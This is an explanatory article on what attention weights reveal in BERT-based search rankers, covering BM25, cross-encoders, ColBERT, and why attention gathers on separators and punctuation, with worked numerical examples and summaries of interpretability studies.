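# What attention weights show in BERT-based search rankers: rare words, punctuation and query-term matching

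## How does a BERT ranker score a document, and what is an attention weight?

A search engine ranks documents by giving each candidate a relevance score for the query and sorting by that score. Since 2019, many of the models that produce these scores have been versions of BERT, a neural network for text that researchers at Google published in 2018. BERT is a transformer, which means that every piece of its input can draw on every other piece through a mechanism called attention. For each pair of pieces, this mechanism computes a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, which anyone with a copy of the model can print out. The weights might show which words led a ranker to place one document above another, such as rare words or words that the query and document share, but they might also fall mostly on full stops.

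*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to explain search results, lists the top five documents for the query "can you do yoga from a chair". A page of ten yoga poses for a chair ranks first, with a score of 9.37. A buying guide to yoga ball chairs ranks fourth, with 9.31. The guide contains both main words of the query but answers a different question. The scores don't show why it came so close to the top result.

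### Fetching first, scoring second

BERT is too slow to score every document in a large collection. In *ColBERT*, Khattab and Zaharia (2020) timed the smaller of its two standard sizes at 10.7 seconds for a thousand passages on a data-centre GPU, and a collection may hold millions. Search systems therefore use a faster method to fetch candidates, then use BERT to rescore only those, a step called reranking. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, describe such a pipeline for answering questions. A standard method such as BM25 fetches about a thousand passages, BERT gives each a new score, and the best ten or fifty go to a component that produces the answer.

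BM25 works by counting words. A term's document frequency is the number of documents in the collection that contain it, and its inverse document frequency (IDF) turns that count into a measure of rarity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, define IDF as −log P, where P is the term's frequency over the collection. If P is the share of documents that contain the term, a word that occurs in every document has an IDF of 0, and the value climbs as the word gets rarer. BM25 multiplies each query term's IDF by a term-frequency part (TF) and adds up the products:

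score(q, d) = Σ IDF(qᵢ) × TF(qᵢ, d)

The TF part grows with the number of times the term occurs in the document, but by less and less, and it shrinks for documents that are longer than average. Its standard form is

TF = f (k + 1) / (f + k (1 − b + b × L / A))

where f is the number of occurrences, L the document's length, A the average length in the collection, and k and b are constants, commonly about 1.2 and 0.75.

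If 1,000 documents in a collection of a million contain "yoga" and 50,000 contain "chair", the IDF of "yoga" is ln(1,000), or 6.9, and that of "chair" is ln(20), or 3.0. With k at 1.2 and documents of average length, a word that occurs once has a TF of 1 and a word that occurs ten times has a TF of 1.96. TF stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. For the query "chair yoga", a document that contains each word once scores 9.9. A document that contains "yoga" once but not "chair" scores 6.9, which is higher than the 5.9 for a document that contains "chair" ten times but not "yoga".

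Document frequency is the number of documents in a collection that contain a term, so it can't be computed from one query and one document, which are all a BERT ranker receives. Choi and colleagues point out that BERT's training tasks use sentences and never involve counting over a whole collection, so a BERT ranker must have learned any information it holds about inverse document frequency (IDF) indirectly.

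BERT rankers are usually tested on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million web passages and about a million real Bing queries. Annotators marked one passage, or very few, as relevant to each query. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, and MRR@10 counts only the first ten positions. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is the sum of the results' relevance grades, with lower positions weighted less, divided by the sum for a perfect ordering.

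On MS MARCO's development queries, Nogueira and Cho report an MRR@10 (multiplied by 100) of 16.7 for BM25 and 36.5 for BM25 followed by the larger BERT. They trained BERT on less than 2 per cent of the available examples, and more training brought no gain. However, MS MARCO suits BERT unusually well. In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao and Liu (2019) nearly doubled BM25's MRR on MS MARCO with a similar model. On a collection of general web pages with keyword queries, the same model reached an NDCG@20 of 0.241, below the 0.268 of an older learning method that combines hand-made features. They attribute the difference to MS MARCO's question-and-answer form, which is close to what BERT's original training prepares it for. Findings about attention on MS MARCO may also not carry over to keyword search.

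### One sequence or two

Nogueira and Cho's ranker is a cross-encoder: it reads the query and the document together, as one sequence. BERT works on tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave it a vocabulary of 30,000 of them, so an uncommon word often arrives in several pieces. A cross-encoder's input runs

[CLS] query [SEP] document [SEP]

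[CLS] is a special token that opens every input, and [SEP] marks where each text ends. Shorter descriptions omit the final [SEP], but the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes it. Each token enters the network as a sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first text or the second. Nogueira and Cho limited queries to 64 tokens and the whole sequence to 512.

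BERT comes in two main sizes. Base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so 144 heads; Large has 24 layers of 16, so 384. A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that decide how much each token draws on every other. As the sequence passes up through the layers, each position keeps its place while its vector changes and takes in material from the other positions. After the last layer the ranker uses one vector only, the final vector h of [CLS], and computes

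score = w · h + b

where w and b are numbers learned in training. Nogueira and Cho converted this output into a probability that the passage is relevant. Training pushed the probability up for passages that annotators had marked relevant and down for the other passages that BM25 had fetched. The model scores each passage by itself and never compares it with its rivals.

Joint reading takes a lot of computation per query, because the ranker can't process documents before the query arrives. A bi-encoder encodes the query and document separately and compares the results. Qiao and Liu tried a simple version that scored each document by the cosine similarity between its [CLS] vector and the query's. Its MRR@10 on MS MARCO was only 0.043, against 0.337 for their cross-encoder. They concluded that BERT's strength in ranking comes from attention between the two texts, and they advised against encoding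 them separately.

Khattab and Zaharia's ColBERT narrows that conclusion a good deal. It too encodes the texts separately, but it keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. The score is

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For each query token, ColBERT finds the document token with the most similar vector, then adds up these similarities to score the document. If the best match for "yoga" has a similarity of 0.9 and the best match for "chair" 0.7, they add 1.6 to the score. On MS MARCO, ColBERT reached an MRR@10 of 34.9, compared with 36.0 for a cross-encoder that Khattab and Zaharia built on the same BERT Base and trained with the same loss. ColBERT reranked a thousand passages in 61 milliseconds, while the cross-encoder took 10,700. Separate encoding alone therefore does not explain why Qiao and Liu's version did poorly.

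ColBERT applies attention within the query and within the document separately, so no attention weight connects a query token with a document token. The formula above matches their tokens afterwards. A study that looks for query-document matching in attention weights therefore needs a cross-encoder. Khattab and Zaharia also drop the vectors of a document's punctuation marks, on the hypothesis that ranking does not need them. They do this only after BERT has run, so a comma can still affect the vectors of neighbouring tokens through attention, even though no query token can match it.

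Both designs are still in use. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published guide for practitioners, cites Walmart's search engine as a large-scale deployment of BERT-based cross-encoders. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026) reports that a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters, about the size of BERT Base, ranked medical procedures better than a language model with 4 billion, and that models of its size can run on ordinary CPUs. The comparison favoured the small model, which was fine-tuned on the task, while the large one was given only an optimised prompt.

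### What one attention head computes

Attention in BERT follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. This "query" is unrelated to the search query, and every token has a query vector, even a full stop. Stacking the vectors of each type, with one row per token, gives the matrices Q, K and V.

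To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of every token in the sequence, including its own. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. Softmax then raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these powers by their sum. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise give very large dot products, which push softmax to extremes where the network hardly learns.

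Suppose a head receives only four tokens: the query word "yoga", a [SEP], and the document words "chair" and "yoga". Let d be 4, so √d is 2. The table uses invented numbers to show how the head updates the query's "yoga".

| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yoga (query) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
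| [SEP] | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.02) |
| chair (document) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | (0, 8) | (0, 0.26) |
| yoga (document) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | (3, 1) | (1.93, 0.64) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (2.02, 0.92). Most of it comes from the document's "yoga", so this head has matched the query word with the same word in the document. [SEP] has about seven times the weight of "chair", but "chair" adds more than ten times as much to the output because its value vector is long and that of [SEP] is close to zero. An attention weight is the share of a token's value vector that is added to the output, so the weight alone doesn't measure the token's importance.

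The weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful. If all four dot products were −20, a strong mismatch, each token would still get a weight of 0.25, because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Since the head cannot give every token a weight of zero, the closest it can come to doing nothing is to put its weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero. On one interpretation, separators serve this purpose.

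Softmax imposes this constraint, but other designs avoid it. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tried sigmoid weights, which the network computes separately, so they do not have to add up to a fixed total. In the mismatch above, all four sigmoid weights would be below 0.0001. Because BERT uses softmax, a large weight can mean that a token was useful or only that the weights had to add up to the fixed total.

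Every token gets its own row of weights, so even this toy head produces 16 weights. An input of 512 tokens produces 262,144 weights in each head, and about 100 million across all the heads in BERT Large. Any general statement about what attention follows is based on an average or a selection of these weights, and even a striking picture of one head on one query is very weak evidence for such a statement.

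Several more steps lie between the weights and the ranking score. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector, so a token keeps much of its old content even if every head gives it a weight near zero. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. From the second layer on, the vectors that a head mixes are already blends of several tokens, so a weight on the position of "chair" is no longer purely a weight on that word. In the last layer of a cross-encoder, only the [CLS] row of attention weights can affect the score, because the ranker ignores the other final vectors.

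Attention weights are still useful to examine because attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. The word "yoga" in a document can affect a cross-encoder's score only through some head or chain of heads. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to track sentence structure.

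### Three claims about the weights

Early work on BERT rankers led to three claims about what attention does in these models, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

The claim that attention favors rarer tokens comes from Choi and colleagues, who compared the attention weights from [CLS] to query tokens with the tokens' IDF. After fine-tuning for ColBERT, a few heads in the last layer gave rarer tokens more weight. If heads like these also affect the score, a BERT ranker has partly relearned BM25. Later researchers have looked for a BM25-like circuit inside cross-encoders.

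Another claim is that attention matches query terms with the same terms in the document, as the invented head did with "yoga". Qiao and Liu are an early source for this claim, but their evidence came from ranking scores, not attention weights. They deleted words from passages one at a time and found that the words whose removal changed the score most were often question words or close paraphrases of them. A ranker could depend on such words even if no attention head visibly linked them to the matching words in the question.

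The claim that attention gathers on separators and punctuation is the hardest to reconcile with treating attention weights as a guide to relevance. Qiao and Liu measured attention in their cross-encoder on MS MARCO and found that [CLS] and [SEP] received the most, ahead of every group of actual words.

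## Which tokens receive the most attention in a BERT ranker?

BERT gives separator tokens a large share of its attention even before fine-tuning for ranking. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) ran BERT Base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments and recorded the attention weights in all 144 heads. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, with [CLS] and [SEP] placed as in a cross-encoder's input. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP].

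An even spread over 128 tokens would give the two [SEP] tokens in each input 1/64 of the attention, or 1.6 per cent. Their measured share was more than thirty times that.

The token that receives the most attention changes with depth. Heads in the early layers put much of their weight on [CLS], heads in the middle layers on [SEP], and heads in the deep layers on periods and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second BERT model, which ignores capital letters, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

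Fine-tuning, the further training that turns BERT into a ranker or a classifier, could move this attention to more useful words. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT Base on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other. They drew each head's weights as a square map, with a row for every token that gives attention and a column for every token that receives it. A vertical stripe means that nearly all tokens give attention to the same one.

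Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of the stripes to fall on meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs or negations. To check, they averaged the weights that a token received from all the tokens in the input. If an input contained several nouns, they kept only the highest average, which favours nouns over [CLS] because [CLS] occurs only once. The stripes still fell almost exclusively on [CLS] in the earlier layers and [SEP] in the later ones, on every task. After fine-tuning, a few heads gave more weight to nouns, direct objects or negations than before, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

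Some heads don't produce stripes. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five patterns, then trained an image classifier to sort the rest, which it did with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.86. They thought the maps without a fixed pattern were the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. These made up 32 per cent of maps on one paraphrase task and 61 per cent on a task with pairs of Quora questions. They treat these figures as upper limits on the share of heads that could capture such structure.

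They also looked at the row of weights for [CLS] in the last layer, which matters most for a ranker. On four of the seven tasks, [SEP] received the most weight in that row. On the other three, they found by visual inspection that punctuation marks received the most. One of those three, QNLI, is the closest of the seven to passage ranking because it pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not answer it.

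### Markers, stopwords and regular words

Qiao and Liu made the first such count in a ranker, using their BERT Large cross-encoder fine-tuned on MS MARCO and a random sample of 100 development queries. They sorted the tokens into markers ([CLS] and [SEP]), stopwords and regular words, and measured the attention to each group in all 24 layers.

They counted tokens rather than averaging weights. For each layer and group, they counted how many tokens send "more than average" attention to the group and how many send it a "majority". Suppose "yoga" gives 0.6 of its attention to markers, 0.25 to stopwords and 0.15 to regular words. If "majority" means more than half, which is the natural reading, the only majority count that includes "yoga" is the one for markers. A token that splits its attention 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is not included in any majority count.

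Qiao and Liu don't define either threshold. "More than average" could mean more than a third of a token's attention, more than the group's share of the input, or more than the group receives from a typical token. Their results therefore support ranking the three groups by attention, but not estimating how much each group gets.

In Qiao and Liu's study, the markers ([CLS] and [SEP]) received the most attention as a group. A cross-encoder's input contains only three markers but dozens of words, so the gap per token must be far wider than the gap between groups. Stopwords as a group received as much attention as regular words. In a passage with 30 stopwords and 50 regular words, equal totals would mean that the average stopword receives 1.7 times as much attention as the average regular word, but Qiao and Liu don't give group sizes. They also don't say which group includes punctuation, so their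 results can't show whether full stops receive as much attention in a ranker as they do in the BERT that Clark and colleagues studied.

In deeper layers, fewer tokens received most of the other tokens' attention, and the weights spread over more of the sequence. Qiao and Liu took this as a sign that each token's vector increasingly reflects its context.

They then removed groups of tokens and measured the ranking again. Without the markers, MRR fell by 15 per cent. If that is a relative drop from the model's 0.337 on the development queries, MRR was still about 0.29, far above their BM25 baseline of 0.176. They concluded that BERT uses the markers to tell the two texts apart.

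The drop has other possible causes. Every input in BERT's training contained markers, so an input without them is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar input alone can lower a network's accuracy. Qiao and Liu also don't explain how they obtained a score without [CLS]. They report one figure for both kinds of marker, so we can't tell from it how much the attention on [SEP] contributes.

Removing the stopwords had no effect on MRR. This was the clearest early sign that tokens can receive a lot of attention without affecting the ranking. Qiao and Liu inferred that BERT had learned that stopwords were not useful and that it "dumps redundant attention weights on them". But MRR depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, so the scores of many passages may have changed without changing MRR.

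*Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) reports that stopwords and punctuation play a key role when BERT rankers handle queries in natural language. This finding and Qiao and Liu's seem to conflict, but they can both be true because this one concerns the words of the query, while Qiao and Liu sorted the words of the candidate passages. In the query "can you do yoga from a chair", for example, "from" helps to distinguish doing yoga on a chair from shopping for one, while a "from" in a passage may add nothing.

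### Attention compared with attribution and probes

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, studied a cross-encoder built on BERT Base and trained on MS MARCO. They measured how attention divides among types of token in each layer, how much different parts of the input contribute to the score, and how much information about relevance each token type's vectors contain.

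In most layers, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation drew a large share of the attention but carried little information about relevance, according to the summary in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026). Zhan and colleagues described the extra attention as going to tokens with a high document frequency, such as periods. This is roughly the opposite of BM25, which would give a period almost no weight.

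"High document frequency" may be too broad a description, though. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) ranks about 30,000 tokens by how often they occur in BERT's training data, starting with the most common. The period comes 2nd, the comma 3rd, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. Without these four, the rank correlation between rarity and attention is only 0.28, which means rarer tokens tend to get slightly more attention. These figures come from BERT before any training on ranking, but they suggest that being common is not enough for a token to get as much attention as a period does.

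For the contribution to the score, Zhan and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that compares the real input with a neutral one, the baseline. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature on the way. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

where F is the model's score, x the real input, x′ the baseline and t the fraction of the path covered so far. The attributions of all features add up to the difference between the two scores, F(x) − F(x′).

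A toy model multiplies two features, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). At point t on the path from baseline to input, the features are 2t and 3t. The score's slope with respect to the first feature is 3t, which integrates to 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 3. The slope for the second feature is 2t, which integrates to 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the model's full score. In BERT, the features are the components of the token vectors, so adding up their attributions over all tokens of one type gives that type's contribution.

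To build a baseline, Zhan and colleagues replaced the part of the input under study, for instance the query, with [PAD], the filler token BERT uses to make inputs equal in length. As Vast and colleagues point out, they did this only for relevant pairs, so the attributions show what supports a high score for a good passage but not what keeps a bad passage's score low. Vast and colleagues instead computed attributions jointly for a relevant and a non-relevant passage for the same query, which is closer to what a ranker has to do.

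Zhan and colleagues used probes to test whether evidence of relevance collects at the tokens that receive the attention. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, here relevance, from a network's frozen vectors. If [SEP] gathered the evidence for the ranking decision, a probe given only the [SEP] vector should separate relevant passages from the others fairly well. Document tokens attend heavily to [SEP], but the probe found no strong relevance signal in its vector.

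A probe may give a weak result because the vector lacks the information or because the probe can't read the form it's in. Even a strong result wouldn't show whether the ranker uses what the probe finds. The attributions don't depend on what a probe can read, so they make the case against these tokens stronger than probes alone would. [CLS] is a partial exception because the score is computed from its final vector, but Vast and colleagues find that information about relevance reaches [CLS] only in the last few layers.

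Vast and colleagues also tested how far the result extends beyond one model, using three cross-encoders: MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT with 33 million parameters, and rankers built on BERT Base and BERT Large. The queries came from test sets derived from MS MARCO and from six other collections on subjects such as finance and medicine. The researchers conclude that the [SEP] tokens convey no relevance information.

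The evidence that [SEP] is irrelevant is clear for MiniLM, where attention to and from [SEP] has very low attributions. In the rankers built on BERT Base and BERT Large, however, some transfers that involve [SEP] are among the most important 1 per cent of components, and Vast and colleagues see no obvious explanation. One of these, from the query to the first [SEP], ranks high on average across the six other collections, but not in every one of them. The claim that [SEP] is irrelevant is therefore least secure for these two models, the sizes that the studies of 2019 and 2020 used.

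Zhan and colleagues warned that excess attention on such tokens might make a ranker less robust. Concentrated attention is a more direct problem for rerankers that use attention weights as the relevance score. *ReAttn* (2026) reports that in these rerankers, a few tokens in a few documents receive most of the attention, which makes the remaining documents hard to tell apart.

Notes accompanying Zhan and colleagues' code reportedly say that the distribution of attention does not differ significantly between relevant and irrelevant pairs. If so, the total attention each token type receives would not show whether a passage is relevant. The notes also correct the legend of the paper's first plot, so anyone who takes values from the printed version should check them against the correction.

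### What the averages hide

Figures such as "over half of attention goes to [SEP]" are averages over many heads, so they can hide a single head that matches the query with the document. Suppose eleven of a layer's twelve heads give [SEP] a weight of 0.7 and the document's "yoga" 0.01, while the twelfth, which does the matching, gives [SEP] 0.1 and "yoga" 0.6. The layer's average is then 0.65 for [SEP] and only 0.06 for "yoga".

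Similarly, in the BERT model that Clark and colleagues studied, layer 8 is in the range where [SEP] takes more than half of the attention, yet some of its heads closely track grammatical relations. One links direct objects to their verbs. If its prediction is taken to be the word with the highest weight, excluding [SEP] and [CLS], it is right 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another head in the same layer links words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 per cent for the fixed-distance method. A head can therefore put much of its weight on [SEP] and still pick out the right word with the remainder.

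Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that do something closer to ranking. They replaced each head's weights with equal ones, one head at a time, and measured accuracy again. The same pair of heads, in layers 2 and 4, mattered to two models, one trained to rate how similar two sentences are and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On random inputs, both heads gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. Both are in early layers, where attention on average goes mostly to [CLS].

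Averaging over the tokens that give attention can also mislead. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) examined a bi-encoder and found that, in its earlier layers, unimportant tokens attended heavily to [SEP], but repeated occurrences of relevant words did not. Most tokens in a passage are unimportant to any given query, so the average mostly reflects their attention.

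In the last layer, only the weights that [CLS] gives affect the score, and these may also differ greatly from the average. Clark and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention with entropy, −Σ α ln α, where α runs over the weights that one token gives. Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In BERT before fine-tuning, the entropy of the last-layer [CLS] weights averaged 3.89, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. In the models that Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned, the same weights favoured [SEP] or punctuation, so a figure for one version of BERT can't be assumed to hold for another.

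Averaging attention over many queries and passages can also hide how a head responds to relevance. Vast and colleagues compared each head's attention on relevant and non-relevant pairs, which revealed heads that specialise in matches between query and document. Those heads were also among the components with the highest attributions, although [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation receive much more attention overall.

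## Why does attention gather on punctuation and separators?

Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP], which marks the end of a text, attracts attention because BERT stores a summary of the text there for other tokens to read. To build that summary, [SEP] would have to attend to the words of its text, but it gives more than 90 per cent of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

### A way for a head to do nothing

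Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. For most tokens, a head that specialises in one relation has no related token to attend to, but its weights must still add up to 1. For example, the head in layer 8 that links direct objects to their verbs puts most of its weight on [SEP] for tokens other than nouns.

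If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, changing its weight should make little difference to what BERT outputs. To check, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's loss, its error at predicting hidden words, with respect to each attention weight. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] are very small.

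Short value vectors would explain this. If oᵢ is the head's output for token i, vⱼ the value vector of token j, and αᵢⱼ the weight that i gives j, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

A token whose value vector is close to zero has a gradient close to zero, however large its weight.

However, the gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone. In a real head, if [SEP] loses 0.5 of the weight, the other tokens must gain a total of 0.5, and their value vectors may be long. The test therefore shows that BERT takes little content from [SEP], but it doesn't show that a head would work equally well if it couldn't put weight on [SEP]. The test also used BERT's original training task, not ranking.

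A stronger test is to give BERT another way to do nothing and see what changes. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, did this because they wanted to store BERT's numbers in 8 bits each, but a few extreme values, called outliers, made rounding very inaccurate. In a BERT Base model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences, over 97 per cent of the outliers in layers 10 and 11 occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. The attention head linked to the most outliers often put almost all its weight on these same tokens, which had small value vectors.

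Bondarenko and colleagues trace the outliers to softmax. For a head to put 99 per cent of its weight on one token out of 128 and spread the rest evenly, that token's input to softmax must exceed each of the others by about 9.4. A weight of exactly zero would require an infinite gap, so training keeps widening the gap by making the network produce extreme values.

They changed softmax so that small weights become exactly zero. In one version, the new weight is

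max(0, 1.03 × old weight − 0.03)

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008. This formula turns that weight into 0, so the head adds nothing. Training BERT from scratch with this change reduced the largest values in the output of its attention layers from 735 to 20 on average. Its perplexity, a measure of error at predicting hidden words, improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41.

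This is good evidence that BERT produces outliers because its heads need a way to do nothing. The evidence about attention is weaker, because Bondarenko and colleagues measured outliers across the whole model but examined attention only in example heads. The no-op account is still the usual explanation for BERT. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), for example, describes special tokens as places where BERT puts redundant attention.

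### Large weights on short vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* measures what each token adds to a head's output. It multiplies the attention weight by the length, or norm, of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it:

contribution = ‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᵒ

Here x is the token's current vector, Wᵛ and bᵛ produce the value vector, and Wᵒ is the output matrix.

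Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "yoga" a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. [SEP] then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and "yoga" contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. [SEP] contributes a fifth as much as "yoga" despite having four times the weight.

The weight on [SEP] still matters in this example. If "yoga" had all the weight, it would contribute 2 instead of 0.4, so the attention to [SEP] cuts its contribution by 80 per cent. By attending to [SEP], a head can reduce the contributions of all other tokens, even if [SEP] itself contributes almost nothing.

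Kobayashi and colleagues, who proposed the method, applied it to pre-trained BERT Base and the Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues had used. They found that [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas contributed far less than their attention weights suggested. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so [SEP] tends to have shorter vectors where it receives more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support the no-op account more strongly for [SEP] than for punctuation.

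The same measurements show how BERT reduces the influence of common words. A token's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. When special tokens, full stops and commas were excluded, the correlation with length was still 0.69. A stopword can therefore receive as much attention as a rare word but contribute less, which may partly explain why Qiao and colleagues could delete stopwords from passages without lowering MRR.

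Small models may not discount frequent words. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the analysis to the steps around attention, including the one that adds a head's output to the token's existing vector. BERT Base discounted frequent words and BERT Large did so more strongly, but four smaller versions of BERT showed no such effect or the opposite one. Search systems often use compact rankers to save time, so findings from BERT Base need checking on those models.

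A vector's length is also an incomplete measure of its importance. Two long vectors can cancel out because they point in opposite directions, and a short vector can have a large effect if later layers are very sensitive to its direction.

### Removing the weight that cannot affect the output

Another method asks which part of the attention weights could change without any change in the output. BERT Base has value vectors with 64 components. When an input has more tokens than that, many different sets of weights give exactly the same output. It is then possible to split the matrix of attention weights, A, into two parts:

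A = A∥ + A⊥, where A∥V = 0

V is the matrix of value vectors. The part A∥ does not affect the output, and the remaining part, A⊥, is called effective attention.

If the value vectors of the two tokens in the previous example have one component each, 0.1 for [SEP] and 2 for "yoga", the weights (0.8, 0.2) give an output of 0.48. These weights split into two parts. The first, (0.788, −0.0394), contributes 0.788 × 0.1 − 0.0394 × 2 = 0 to the output. Subtracting it leaves the effective attention, (0.012, 0.2394), which also gives 0.48. The weight on [SEP] therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.012 without changing the output.

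Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT Base on five language tasks and sorted its attention maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier. When they switched from standard to effective attention, the share of maps with only vertical stripes, the pattern associated with separators, fell on every task. It fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent on a paraphrase task and from 35.5 to 13.6 per cent on a sentence-similarity task. The largest drop, from 27.9 to 5.1 per cent, was on QNLI, the question-and-answer task closest to ranking. But the standard-attention figures for QNLI are almost identical to another task's across all five patterns, so one set may be a copying error.

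Sun and Marasović also examined the attention weights from [CLS] in the last layer. With effective attention, [SEP] was no longer dominant on any task except single-sentence sentiment classification. Punctuation also received less weight, nouns, verbs and pronouns received more, and the weight on [CLS] hardly changed.

This last result conflicts with the norm-based analysis, in which [CLS] contributed little. One possible reason is that Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, while Sun and Marasović studied it afterwards. Neither study used a ranker, but rankers are also fine-tuned, so Sun and Marasović's setting is closer.

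Effective attention and the norm-based analysis agree on [SEP] and punctuation, but they aren't independent. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output. It therefore tends to take weight away from tokens with short value vectors, which also score low in the norm-based analysis. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than 1, so they can't be read as proportions.

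### Common tokens and attention sinks

Short value vectors explain how BERT can put large weights on a token without taking much from it, but not why the token is a separator or a full stop. Clark and colleagues pointed out that [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and that BERT's training never hides them. Of the other tokens in their data, full stops and commas are the most common except for "the". When a head has to put its weight somewhere, one of these tokens is nearly always available.

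Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found two unusual components among the 768 in BERT Base's token vectors. In most layers, the size of these components correlates with how common the token is in BERT's training text and with how much attention it receives from all the other tokens. When the researchers set the 48 parameters that control the two components to zero, the vertical stripes disappeared in an example from layer 10. Accuracy on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent.

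Such a large drop could still be consistent with the idea that attention to [SEP] does nothing, because a head that can no longer avoid updating a token may add unwanted information to it. The 48 parameters also affect every token's vector in every layer, so the drop may have little to do with attention.

To test whether frequency causes the effect, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. They then removed the outlier component whose loss did the most damage in each model and measured accuracy on MNLI.

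| Training text | Accuracy of full model (%) | Accuracy without the component (%) |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| [SEP] only once every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| [SEP] after every sentence, about half of common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Making [SEP] about ten times rarer did not weaken the effect, but making common words rarer almost removed it. This suggests that the imbalance between common and rare tokens matters more than the frequency of [SEP]. However, the comparison measures accuracy rather than attention. The altered text also produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference.

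Since 2023, researchers have used the term "attention sink" for a token that draws attention from most others regardless of its meaning. Most work on sinks concerns generative models that process text from left to right. In these models, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it a convenient sink. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so this explanation doesn't apply. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in one generative model to three components. Other models have sinks but lack at least one of these components, so the paper concludes that sinks have no single mechanism.

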